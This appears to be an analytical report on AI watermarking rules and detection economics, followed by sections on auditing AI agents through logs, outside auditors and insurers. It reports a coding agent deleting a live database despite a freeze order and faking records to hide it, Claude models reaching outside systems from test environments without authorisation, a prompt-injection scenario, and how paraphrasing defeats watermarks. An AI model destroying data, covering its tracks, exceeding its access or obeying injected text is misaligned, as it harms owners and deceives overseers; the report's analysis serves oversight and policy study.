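The 38% figure is generous, because five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images and six relied entirely on metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture, which anyone can delete. But the researchers may have missed marks that providers did not disclose.

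Large companies have their own reasons to mark images. Many also run a social network or search engine and want to track AI content there, and developers want to avoid training models on too much AI output because it makes them worse. Developers of small apps have neither concern, and their customers often prefer pictures that don't look artificial. Nine of the 50 systems added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

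Google was the main exception for text. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that the company has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed a text watermarking method in 2022, and The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark it had not released. According to the newsletter God of Prompt, the Journal attributed the delay to concerns including false positives and competitive risk. In a company survey described by the Journal, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

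The survey supports the case for a legal duty. A watermark helps teachers and editors, who pay OpenAI nothing for it, and exposes some paying customers' use of AI. If only one company marks its text, it risks losing those customers to a rival, but the risk shrinks if the law requires every rival to do the same.

### Article 50 and its code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a later regulation gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The maximum fine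 is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The act applies this duty to open-source systems but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. A separate rule requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the text needs no label if a human has genuinely reviewed it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

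The marking duty falls on the provider of the finished system, such as an app, not on the developer of the model inside it. Calabresi's test, which places a cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, would probably put the duty on the developer, because a developer that built a robust watermark into its model could mark the output of every app that used it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues could identify who developed an app's model, it was nearly always one of a handful of companies. The researchers suggest that the EU could treat companies selling ready-to-use access to their models as system providers, which would bring them under the duty.

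The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, drafted by six independent experts. Providers that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the member states' AI Board have approved it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), by Paul Friedl, sets out the main commitments:

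- Providers use at least two layers of marking, chiefly metadata and an invisible watermark, and keep testing and updating them.
- Their terms of use forbid customers to remove or tamper with the marks.
- They give the public a free detector, though they may restrict access to detectors for free-form text.

Tools that look for signs of AI without relying on a mark are optional. About 190 organisations have signed the code. According to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, 82 of them signed the section that commits providers to building a detector.

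Because Article 50 qualifies its requirements by technical feasibility, it resembles a negligence rule whose standard of care changes as the technology improves. A study for the European Commission (2026) called existing methods for marking text "promising". *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) compared the main families of text watermark and concluded that none yet meets all four of the act's standards. A provider may therefore comply even if its mark often fails, and it is not yet clear how much failure regulators will accept.

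### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the usual standard for metadata. When a program creates a picture, it attaches a record of what made the file and signs that record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the signed record or the picture it describes, the check fails.

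Removing the record is much easier than forging it. A screenshot contains none of the original metadata, and many social networks strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A file without a record could come from a camera, an AI system that doesn't mark its output, or one that does but whose record was removed. The code therefore calls for a second layer of marking in the content itself. OpenAI has attached C2PA records to AI images since 2024, and in May 2026 it also began to use SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which is embedded in the pixels.

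### How a text watermark works

Digital images contain noise that people can't see, so software can hide a pattern in it. Text has very little room for this, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026). The most common solution is to hide the pattern in the choice of words.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It estimates how likely each possible next token is and picks one partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides between them. With a watermark, the model instead uses a number calculated from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check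 whether the words match the result.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidates for the next word according to their usual probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. It then compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the preceding words determine each candidate's score, and the higher-scoring candidate advances. The model writes the word that wins the final round. Google tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no measurable loss of quality.

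Suppose the tournament has one round and two candidates, and each word has an equal chance of scoring 0 or 1. The model gives equal probability to "overcast" and "grey". Half the time it draws the same word twice, and that word's score averages 0.5. The rest of the time it draws both words and the tournament keeps the one with the higher score, which averages 0.75. Watermarked words therefore average 0.625, compared with 0.5 for human writing. The detector averages the scores over a passage and reports a watermark if the result is so high that only 1% of human passages would reach it.

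Each score also depends on earlier words, so changing one word can spoil several scores. If the calculation uses the four preceding words, one change can spoil five scores, and replacing a quarter of the words at random leaves only about 24% of the scores intact (0.75 to the fifth power). The approximate detection rates in this example are as follows.

| Free word choices in the passage | Detected if unedited | Detected after a quarter of the words change |
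|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 57% | 4% |
| 200 | 89% | 7% |
| 400 | More than 99% | 13% |

The real tournament has more rounds, which strengthens the evidence from each choice. But many words in real text have no good alternative. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", for example, the only right word is "Mathematica". If a model gives the next word a 99% probability, it will nearly always draw that word twice, and the average score rises only to 0.505. Computer code and mathematics contain many such predictable words, so they carry a weaker watermark than ordinary prose.

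OpenAI's tests of its own watermarking method, textGrain, show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the results at a target false positive rate of 1%. In writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

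Even a correct detection doesn't prove that an AI wrote the text. If a journalist asks Claude to translate her own article, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. If she only asks it to correct the punctuation, it may change too little for a watermark to be detectable. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that such watermarks will cover some text they shouldn't and miss some they should cover, even when nobody is trying to evade them.

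### What the AI companies did

Anthropic promised to watermark the text of every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026. The promise covered all regions because Anthropic had no durable way to limit the watermark to one. Its current support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists 19 models with text watermarks, many of them launched before the law's August date. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples words.

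Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, links to a Business Insider story about users who cancelled their subscriptions over the watermark. He argues that the burden will fall mainly on people who use AI properly. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute about who wrote something, so the customers' concern is understandable. Hospitals bought fewer electronic records systems when the records could help their opponents in court. Evidence from a text watermark may harm the customer instead of the firm that adopts the tool, but the firm can still lose the customer.

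In August, OpenAI's help page described text provenance only as a goal. On 5 October the company announced that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, for users in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers who reach its models through their own software can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

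Google had less to change because it was already watermarking Gemini's text. But The Next Web reported in August that Google had not yet introduced text marking specifically for the European rules.

The AI Act very probably caused Anthropic and OpenAI to start watermarking text. Both companies say they are responding to the law, and OpenAI had been able to watermark text for years. OpenAI also does so by default only in the EU, which is further evidence because a company that wanted a watermark for its own reasons would have less reason to limit it to the EU. A student in Ohio can still get unmarked text from ChatGPT but not from current Claude models, so some of the competitive risk that worried OpenAI now falls on Anthropic.

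There is less evidence on images. Nobody seems to have repeated the 50-system audit with the same method since August, and most of the largest companies were marking images before the law required it. The change among small apps, where only three of 15 had any mark, would be the most informative result.

### Who can read the marks

Anthropic had no detector to offer when it started marking text. On 14 August it said one would follow soon. By early December its support page described a private preview of the detector for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some businesses that have to check their own Claude output can also apply. Anyone can use a separate free tool to check the signed metadata in files, but it doesn't detect text watermarks.

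OpenAI's detection tools for images and audio are open to the public, while researchers and expert organisations have to apply to use its text detector. Google announced a detector for its SynthID marks in May 2025, initially for a limited group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers.

Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. EUobserver published the article on 2 December, the day the grace period for older systems ended. Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

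Public detectors for other kinds of content have problems too. In August, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies whose products met California's size threshold. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own AI. The test came within weeks of the deadline, so some detectors may have improved since.

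There are reasonable arguments for restricting text detectors. Suppose a school checks 1,000 answers of about 150 words each, 100 of which ChatGPT wrote with a watermark. At the rates OpenAI reported, the detector would catch 80 of these and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so about one in ten flagged students would be innocent. If the cheating students had each changed a quarter of the words, the detector would catch only 17 of them and still flag nine innocent students, who would make up more than a third of those flagged.

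Public access also helps people evade detection, since they can keep editing a text until the detector finds nothing. Friedl thinks the code should have taken this risk more seriously for photographs, video and audio, where he believes determined wrongdoers have the most to gain. But restricted access leaves the company that owns the key in control of the evidence. The investor Bill Gurley complained that Anthropic could become "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if nobody else could read its watermark. Letting outside researchers test the detector and publish its error rates would answer part of that complaint.

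AI providers also use separate keys, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT. A teacher who doesn't know which AI a student used would have to try several detectors, even if she had access to them all.

### California and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio but not text. A second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 addresses the publication of intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them.

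| | EU Article 50(2) and its code | California's AI Transparency Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of generative AI | AI providers with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | Platforms that host users' content |
| What it covers | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Intimate images, real or AI-made |
| Main duty | Mark the output and make it detectable | Mark the output | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
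| Detector | Free to the public under the code, with limits allowed for text | Free to the public | None required |
| Penalty | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Civil penalties through the FTC |

California's statute requires a detector, while in Europe the specific commitment to a free detector comes from the voluntary code. But California's penalty is small. A company without a detector for a full year would owe about $1.8m if a court counted one violation a day. For one of the largest AI companies, that may be less than the cost of building and running a good detector, though a smaller provider could find it painful.

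From January 2027, California will also require large social networks, search engines and similar platforms to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard. They will have to tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered something, and they may not knowingly remove the data. This addresses two of the main weaknesses of signed metadata, because the record is more likely to survive when someone shares a picture and users may see a notice without having to find a detector. Ball complains that someone who receives a marked image in a group chat currently learns nothing from the mark.

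The platforms will not have to identify AI content that has no provenance data. They can therefore comply with software that reads a standard record, which is much cheaper than software that analyses the picture. Sites that offer AI models for download will also have to stop knowingly providing systems that don't mark their output. That could help with the open models on Hugging Face, only two of which carried a mark in the audit.

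Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove a reported image whether it is a real photograph or a deepfake, so it gains little from a tool that distinguishes the two. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, which gives it a reason to buy or build hash-matching tools. These duties have applied since May 2026.

As with copyright, a complaint starts the process, so the platform doesn't have to search for victims who haven't complained. The act also protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. Platforms will tend to remove images when in doubt, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image and usually lose very little by removing a lawful one. They also have no strong financial reason to buy tools that would prevent false positives.

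### Who pays for detection

Under both the European code and the Californian law, the provider pays for the mark and the detector, but most of the benefit goes to others. A newspaper that uses the detector to avoid printing a fake photograph doesn't pay the provider for the warning. The provider might recover the cost by raising prices, but then it charges customers for a feature that some of them would pay to avoid.

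Each check should be fairly cheap. A watermark detector only has to recalculate scores from the key, whereas Goedecke estimates that running a text through all of a company's models to see which might have written it would be prohibitively expensive. Developing a robust watermark costs more, as does dealing with people who say the detector wrongly flagged their work. A company saves on both if it offers a basic detector that few people use.

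Neither regime makes the provider pay for the harm that an undetected fake causes. In the model of monitoring, the provider compares the price of a detector with the fine for not having an acceptable one. If regulators accept both, a detector that recognises 95% of the provider's images is worth no more to the provider than one that recognises 60%. The poor results that Indicator found in August are consistent with this incentive, though they could also reflect the difficulty of meeting a new deadline. Regulators could give providers more reason to improve their detectors by publishing each detector's error rates and raising the minimum accuracy they accept as the best detectors improve.

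The free detectors reduce part of the market for independent vendors, because nobody will pay much for a service that only checks whether an image carries OpenAI's mark when OpenAI does that for free. OpenAI also plans to release its text watermark as open-source software, which would make it hard to charge for a basic version.

Vendors can still sell detection that doesn't depend on a mark. Pangram, for example, looks for phrasing patterns common in AI writing, so it can examine text from any model without a key. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that the publishing platform Substack has built Pangram's tools into its service. Substack presumably has commercial reasons for this, as email providers did when they paid for spam filters. Restrictions on the AI companies' text detectors probably help Pangram too, since most people who want to check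 a text have no free official alternative.

This kind of detection can produce more false positives, because a person may happen to write like an AI but is very unlikely to reproduce a secret watermark by accident. But it is the main option when users of open models have removed the watermark or when someone has paraphrased the text. Friedl accepts that such tools are unreliable but argues that the code was wrong to make them entirely optional, because people who want to deceive will remove the marks or use a system that never added them.

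The small apps that Article 50 covers may also be a market for marking software, since they need it but can't spread the cost of developing it over millions of users. Several companies already sell tools that add a watermark after an image has been made. That market would shrink if model developers marked everything at the source, as Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend. A vendor could instead offer a single service that checks content with many AI companies' detectors, but only if those companies gave it access.

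Article 50 by itself gives platforms no reason to buy tools for finding unmarked fakes, because its marking duty falls on AI providers. India's rules put more of the responsibility for detection on the platforms that spread the content, which gives them a legal reason to buy these tools.

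## Agent auditing: logs, outside auditors and insurers

An AI agent uses software tools to do tasks such as booking travel, changing a company's code or paying a supplier, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent does something its owner didn't want, people need to know what it did, whether anyone had permitted it and who should pay. An agent audit is an attempt to answer those questions from records or tests.

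Most agent auditing tools record conduct but don't prevent it, so a firm that fears lawsuits may prefer not to have them. Demand therefore depends heavily on what happens to a firm that has no records.

### An unauthorised purchase

Suppose a travel company runs a booking agent on an AI provider's model. A customer saves her card details, asks the agent to find a flight to Lisbon for under $400, and tells it to check with her before paying. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $2,300.

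The model may have ignored the customer's instruction, or the travel company may have connected the payment tool without an approval step. A website the agent visited may have contained hidden text telling it to buy the most expensive fare, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the customer may have ticked a box that let the agent buy without asking her. If the provider and the travel company both keep logs, each party could probably prove the following.

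| Party | Can prove alone | Cannot prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | What the model received and wrote, which version ran, which tools it tried to use | What the customer agreed to, or whether the payment software required approval |
| Travel company (deployer) | Its instructions to the agent, the permissions it set, the payment | Whether a fault in the model caused the purchase |
| Customer (victim) | The charge, and her request if she kept a copy | Anything that happened between the request and the charge |

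If neither company keeps logs, the customer has little evidence beyond her card statement and her own account. If both keep logs, each can still produce the parts that help it and leave out the rest. The card rules may not protect her either, because her bank could argue that she authorised the agent when she gave it her card.

### What the record has to contain

An audit needs a record of the agent's permissions as well as its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides permissions into four sets: the data an agent may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The log has to preserve these settings as they were when the agent acted, because the travel company could change them after the complaint. If the booking agent hands the payment to a second agent, the log must also record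 the handoff.

The record then has to identify the person or company responsible for the agent. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, the employee appears to have made the purchase. A better system gives each agent its own credentials, which name whoever authorised it and state its spending limit.

Someone also has to protect the log from alteration, including by the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. An agent should therefore be unable to edit its own log. To expose later changes by people, the software can store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored after it. A company that controls the whole log could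 still recalculate the later hashes to hide a change, unless it regularly deposits the latest hash with an outsider. Hashes also can't show that the company recorded everything in the first place.

Finally, an investigator must be able to reconstruct the incident. In the ticket example, the investigator could send the same input to the model without the travel company's software around it. If the model again tries to pay without asking, the provider is more likely to be at fault. The investigator would have to repeat the test many times, because the model's answers vary, and the provider must still have the same version of the model. The investigator would also need a copy of every web page the agent read. Trout and colleagues point out that a page containing a planted instruction may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks. They don't expect investigators to be able to examine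 the model's internal processing soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and providers would have to grant deep access.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. They will create some demand for logging software, but they generally won't cover an agent that books flights.

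The act's logs are also meant mainly to help providers, deployers and regulators spot risks, so a compliant log may not establish who caused a particular loss. Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* that providers of some high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. For those systems, nobody outside the company has to check the logs before the product goes on sale.

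The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but Burnat and Davidson stress that the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company withholds it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company may try to prove otherwise.

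The customer with the Lisbon ticket still couldn't use the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. She might have a claim if the agent had deleted her family photographs, since the directive covers the destruction of personal files.

A separate AI Liability Directive would also have used disclosure and rebuttable presumptions to help victims prove fault-based claims, but the European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation after AI agents reached external organisations during companies' tests. Members of the European Parliament including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss have pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

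The critics have a good point about compensation. The AI Act lets regulators demand information and impose fines, but a fine doesn't repay a business whose systems an agent has damaged. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help that business either, because it compensates individuals and applies only to products on the market.

### When missing records count against the firm

A legal presumption against firms that lack records can give them a reason to keep records. Suppose 1,000 customers a year dispute purchases of $2,000 each made by a company's agents. In 400 cases, the agent exceeded its permission. In the other 600, the customer approved the purchase and then forgot or regretted it. Logs cost $100,000 a year and always show whether the agent had permission. If the company keeps no logs and customers have to prove their case, they win only 50 disputes.

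| Rule | Company's cost without logs | Cost with logs | Keeps logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer must prove the case | $0.1m | $0.9m | No |
| Company without logs loses | $2m | $0.9m | Yes |

Under the ordinary rule, logs cost the company a net $800,000 a year because they prove the 400 good claims. Under the presumption, they save it $1.1m a year because the company can use them to defeat the 600 bad ones. American banks bought cameras for cash machines for the same reason. Hospitals faced no such presumption, and they bought fewer electronic record systems once opponents could demand the records.

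The presumption gives firms the most reason to keep logs when they are often not at fault. A company at fault in more than 95% of disputes would still not keep logs, because they would clear it too rarely to cover their cost. But that company would pay for every loss, which gives it a strong reason to fix its agents. A small firm that can't afford good logs is a harder problem, because it loses even the disputes in which it did nothing wrong.

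The European presumption is narrower than the one in this example. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so a company that never kept logs has nothing to withhold. Two other provisions partly close this gap. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this includes failing to build in legally required logging. From December 2027, a high-risk AI system that can't keep logs will therefore put its company at a serious disadvantage in court, but a company may still gain by recording little about agents that aren't high-risk.

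### Outside auditors

In the United States, the most prominent new demand for outside audits comes from a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that these controls are operating. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls are effective, and a board committee oversees the process and makes sure that problems get fixed.

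The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. That clause followed a series of incidents, including four cases Anthropic had reported in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The accord contained no dates. A Reuters report of 4 December, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that they have no deadline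 for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and showing it very little. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had set out a much more demanding plan in January. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals, governance records and training details. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models used only internally. Its findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for instance after a major new release.

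The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1, the best of current practice, is the proposed baseline for all frontier developers. At level 2, which the leading companies should reach soon, auditors get more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at level 4 could rule out significant deception by the company.

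An auditor hired under the accord could work at either of the two feasible levels, and the company has some reason to prefer the easier one. The company also usually pays the auditor, who will want to keep it as a client. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want researchers to explore other ways of paying for audits. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the conflicts they describe are familiar from financial audits.

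The customer would not learn from either scheme why the agent bought her ticket, because both examine a company's controls in general. They could still help her indirectly if auditors tested whether the company's logs were complete and whether its staff could change them.

### Why insurers exclude AI

An insurer that pays for AI agents' mistakes has a financial interest in how well its customers monitor those agents. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention nor price the risk. Insurers are now removing this exposure. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. State regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

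Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but these are a poor guide for agents because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Agents' abilities are also growing faster than their reliability, which makes the worst accidents more expensive. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a defect in one model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas a fire in one warehouse rarely spreads to the insurer's other customers.

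Some specialist insurers sell policies for AI risks, with limits of up to $50m. Trout and colleagues think the largest businesses will need ten to a hundred times as much cover. They think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

### What insurers would want to see

Before selling such cover, insurers would ask what an agent may do without human approval, who can change its permissions and how the company would restore an earlier version. They would want records of incidents and near misses, and evidence of how often staff override the agent. Trout and colleagues also recommend frequent tests, including attempts to make the agent misbehave, because an annual questionnaire soon goes out of date. Later, insurers might get data directly from model providers, such as which tools an agent uses and how often safety filters block its requests.

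A simplified version of their pricing formula shows what this could be worth to a seller of monitoring tools. Suppose the travel company's agent makes a million bookings a year, and one in 10,000 goes wrong at a cost of $2,000. The expected loss is $200,000. An insurer that keeps 20% of the premium as profit would charge $200,000 ÷ 0.8, or $250,000. If a tool halved the number of bad bookings, the fair premium would fall by $125,000, and the company could pay up to that much for the tool. But cyber insurers' discounts for excellent security reach only about 25%, or $62,500 here. If discounts for monitoring agents were similar, insurance would support a smaller market for tools than the avoided losses justify.

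Insurers also need logs to enforce their exclusions. Many will want to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, to avoid thousands of simultaneous claims. For the Lisbon ticket, they could enforce that exclusion only if the records distinguished a fault in the model from a mistake by the travel company. A policyholder might therefore be reluctant to keep a log that could defeat its own claim. An insurer can overcome this reluctance by making logs a condition of payment, which has much the same effect as a legal presumption against firms without them.

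Insurers have helped spread detection technology before. In 1894, property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, which was causing a new kind of fire. A century later, the laboratory studied devices that detect dangerous electrical arcs and cut the power. It published a standard for them in 1996, and the American electrical code began to require them in 1999.

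The evidence from cyber insurance is less clear. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of American cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and they credit this partly to the security controls those insurers required. But an insurer can also lower that share by charging more or picking safer customers, and the paper acknowledges that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance reduces harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes quarterly tests, and so would benefit if insurers required such standards.

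Trout and colleagues' warning about lawyers runs against that commercial interest. After a cyberattack, an insurer typically brings in a lawyer, who then hires the technical investigators. Firms that want to limit their liability may find lawyers more useful than safety engineers, and the lawyers hide forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence. Trout and colleagues see signs of this in cyber insurance and expect the same with AI. A company with excellent logging software could then still learn little from its accidents.

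They recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that governments change court disclosure rules so that firms gain less by hiding or destroying data. They also favour clearer liability, but not blanket immunity for certified firms. The change in court rules may matter more than the reports, because an insurer that has to pay a victim benefits from weak evidence, as its customer does, even if it would like to learn from the accident when it prices the next policy.

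### Why a vendor may stop at the minimum

The buyer of an agent depends on its vendor for much of the evidence. Burnat and Davidson model a vendor that chooses how auditable to make its product (*t*) and how much to invest in preventing harm (*e*). The buyer, or deployer, then chooses how closely to monitor the product (*m*). The chance of harm is 0.6 − *e* in their worked example, and the chance that usable evidence emerges is 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*). The vendor faces a penalty only if harm occurs and someone can prove it.

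Deployers will buy the product if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a purchasing standard, which the example sets at 0.2. The vendor provides exactly that much, because more auditability would cost money and expose the vendor to more penalties without winning another sale.

Without monitoring by the deployer, the chance of evidence is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. Prevention costs *e*²/2, so each further unit costs the vendor *e* and saves it 0.18 in expected penalties. The vendor therefore stops at *e* = 0.18, far below the 0.6 that would be best for society. Monitoring by the deployer increases the chance of evidence, but it is worthwhile only if the deployer can use the evidence, for example to demand compensation or change supplier. The deployer monitors less as the cost of changing supplier rises.

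| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to change supplier, no outside audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to change supplier, no outside audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to change supplier, strong outside audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The audit accounts for most of the vendor's exposure to penalties in the last row. That exposure is 0.18 without outside auditors. If they add 0.42, it reaches 0.6 and the vendor prevents all harm, however hard it is to change supplier. Liability tied directly to the harm has the same effect in the equations. A vendor that always had to pay for 42% of the harm, whatever evidence its product produced, would invest just as much.

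That last result depends on whether victims can connect the harm to the vendor, which for an agent again requires records. Burnat and Davidson call direct liability a stylised benchmark. They also warn that an audit can become a ritual in which both auditor and company want to look rigorous. Even if its report is impressive, such an audit adds almost nothing to the vendor's exposure.

The model has only one vendor, uses illustrative numbers, and assumes that customers won't pay for auditability above the minimum. Insurers could give customers a reason to pay more by offering larger discounts for better logs. The zero in the last row means that the deployer stops monitoring once the vendor has prevented all harm, because there is nothing left to find. A rule that makes agents much safer could therefore shrink the market for detection tools, although no real agent is likely to become completely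 safe.

### Who designs the record

A vendor can also influence what its records show. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI that acts as a doctor. Courts in the model can rely only on the legally usable record, such as inputs, warnings, prescriptions and outcomes. A patient may get worse because the AI made a mistake, because she didn't follow the treatment, or because the disease progressed naturally. The best liability rule depends on how well courts can tell these causes apart from the record.

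Suppose, for example, that a bad outcome costs $100,000. Careful design by the AI's developer costs $2,500 per patient and makes that outcome four percentage points less likely, which is worth $4,000. Following the treatment costs the patient $2,500 in time and discomfort and also reduces the probability by four points, so both should take care. If the record shows only that the patient got worse, a court can do no more than divide the loss between them.

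| Developer's share of the loss | Developer takes care? | Patient follows treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Half | No | No |
| All | Yes | No |

If each bears half the loss, care costs $2,500 but saves each of them only $2,000, so neither takes care and the apparent compromise is the worst of these rules. No other split gets both to take care, because each would have to bear more than 62.5% of the loss. This is Chan's point that the payment that disciplines the AI also insures the patient against her own hidden conduct. The example exaggerates how readily people would risk their health for compensation, but the conflict between disciplining the AI and keeping the patient careful is real.

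If a record reveals the AI's mistakes, the developer pays when the AI was at fault and the patient bears the other losses, so both take care. Where a mistake by the AI and missed treatment jointly cause the harm, Chan argues that liability should depend on how much each contributed at the margin, rather than on a single cause. Depending on the record, the best rule may be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, shared fault, something like a continuous warranty, or no liability at all.

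But the developer often designs the record, and can do so with future lawsuits in mind. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". A medical AI might log every warning it gave and every tablet the patient missed, but not the symptoms it overlooked. The booking agent's designers could show customers a long screen of terms and log one click as permission for all later purchases. A complete and unaltered log would then make the customer appear responsible for the $2,300 ticket.

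A presumption against firms without records doesn't prevent this, since these firms have plenty. Regulators or insurers would have to specify what the log contains, including facts that may hurt the company keeping it. That would also help independent vendors of logging tools, because a travel company that expects to argue with its AI provider over who caused a loss has good reason to want a log the provider didn't design.

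## Which liability designs would pay for which AI tools

Tools A and B in the earlier example were finished products, and the only question was which one a firm would buy. Many AI detection tools don't exist yet, or don't work well enough. Whether anyone develops them depends on how much future customers will pay, which in turn depends on the legal burden those customers carry.

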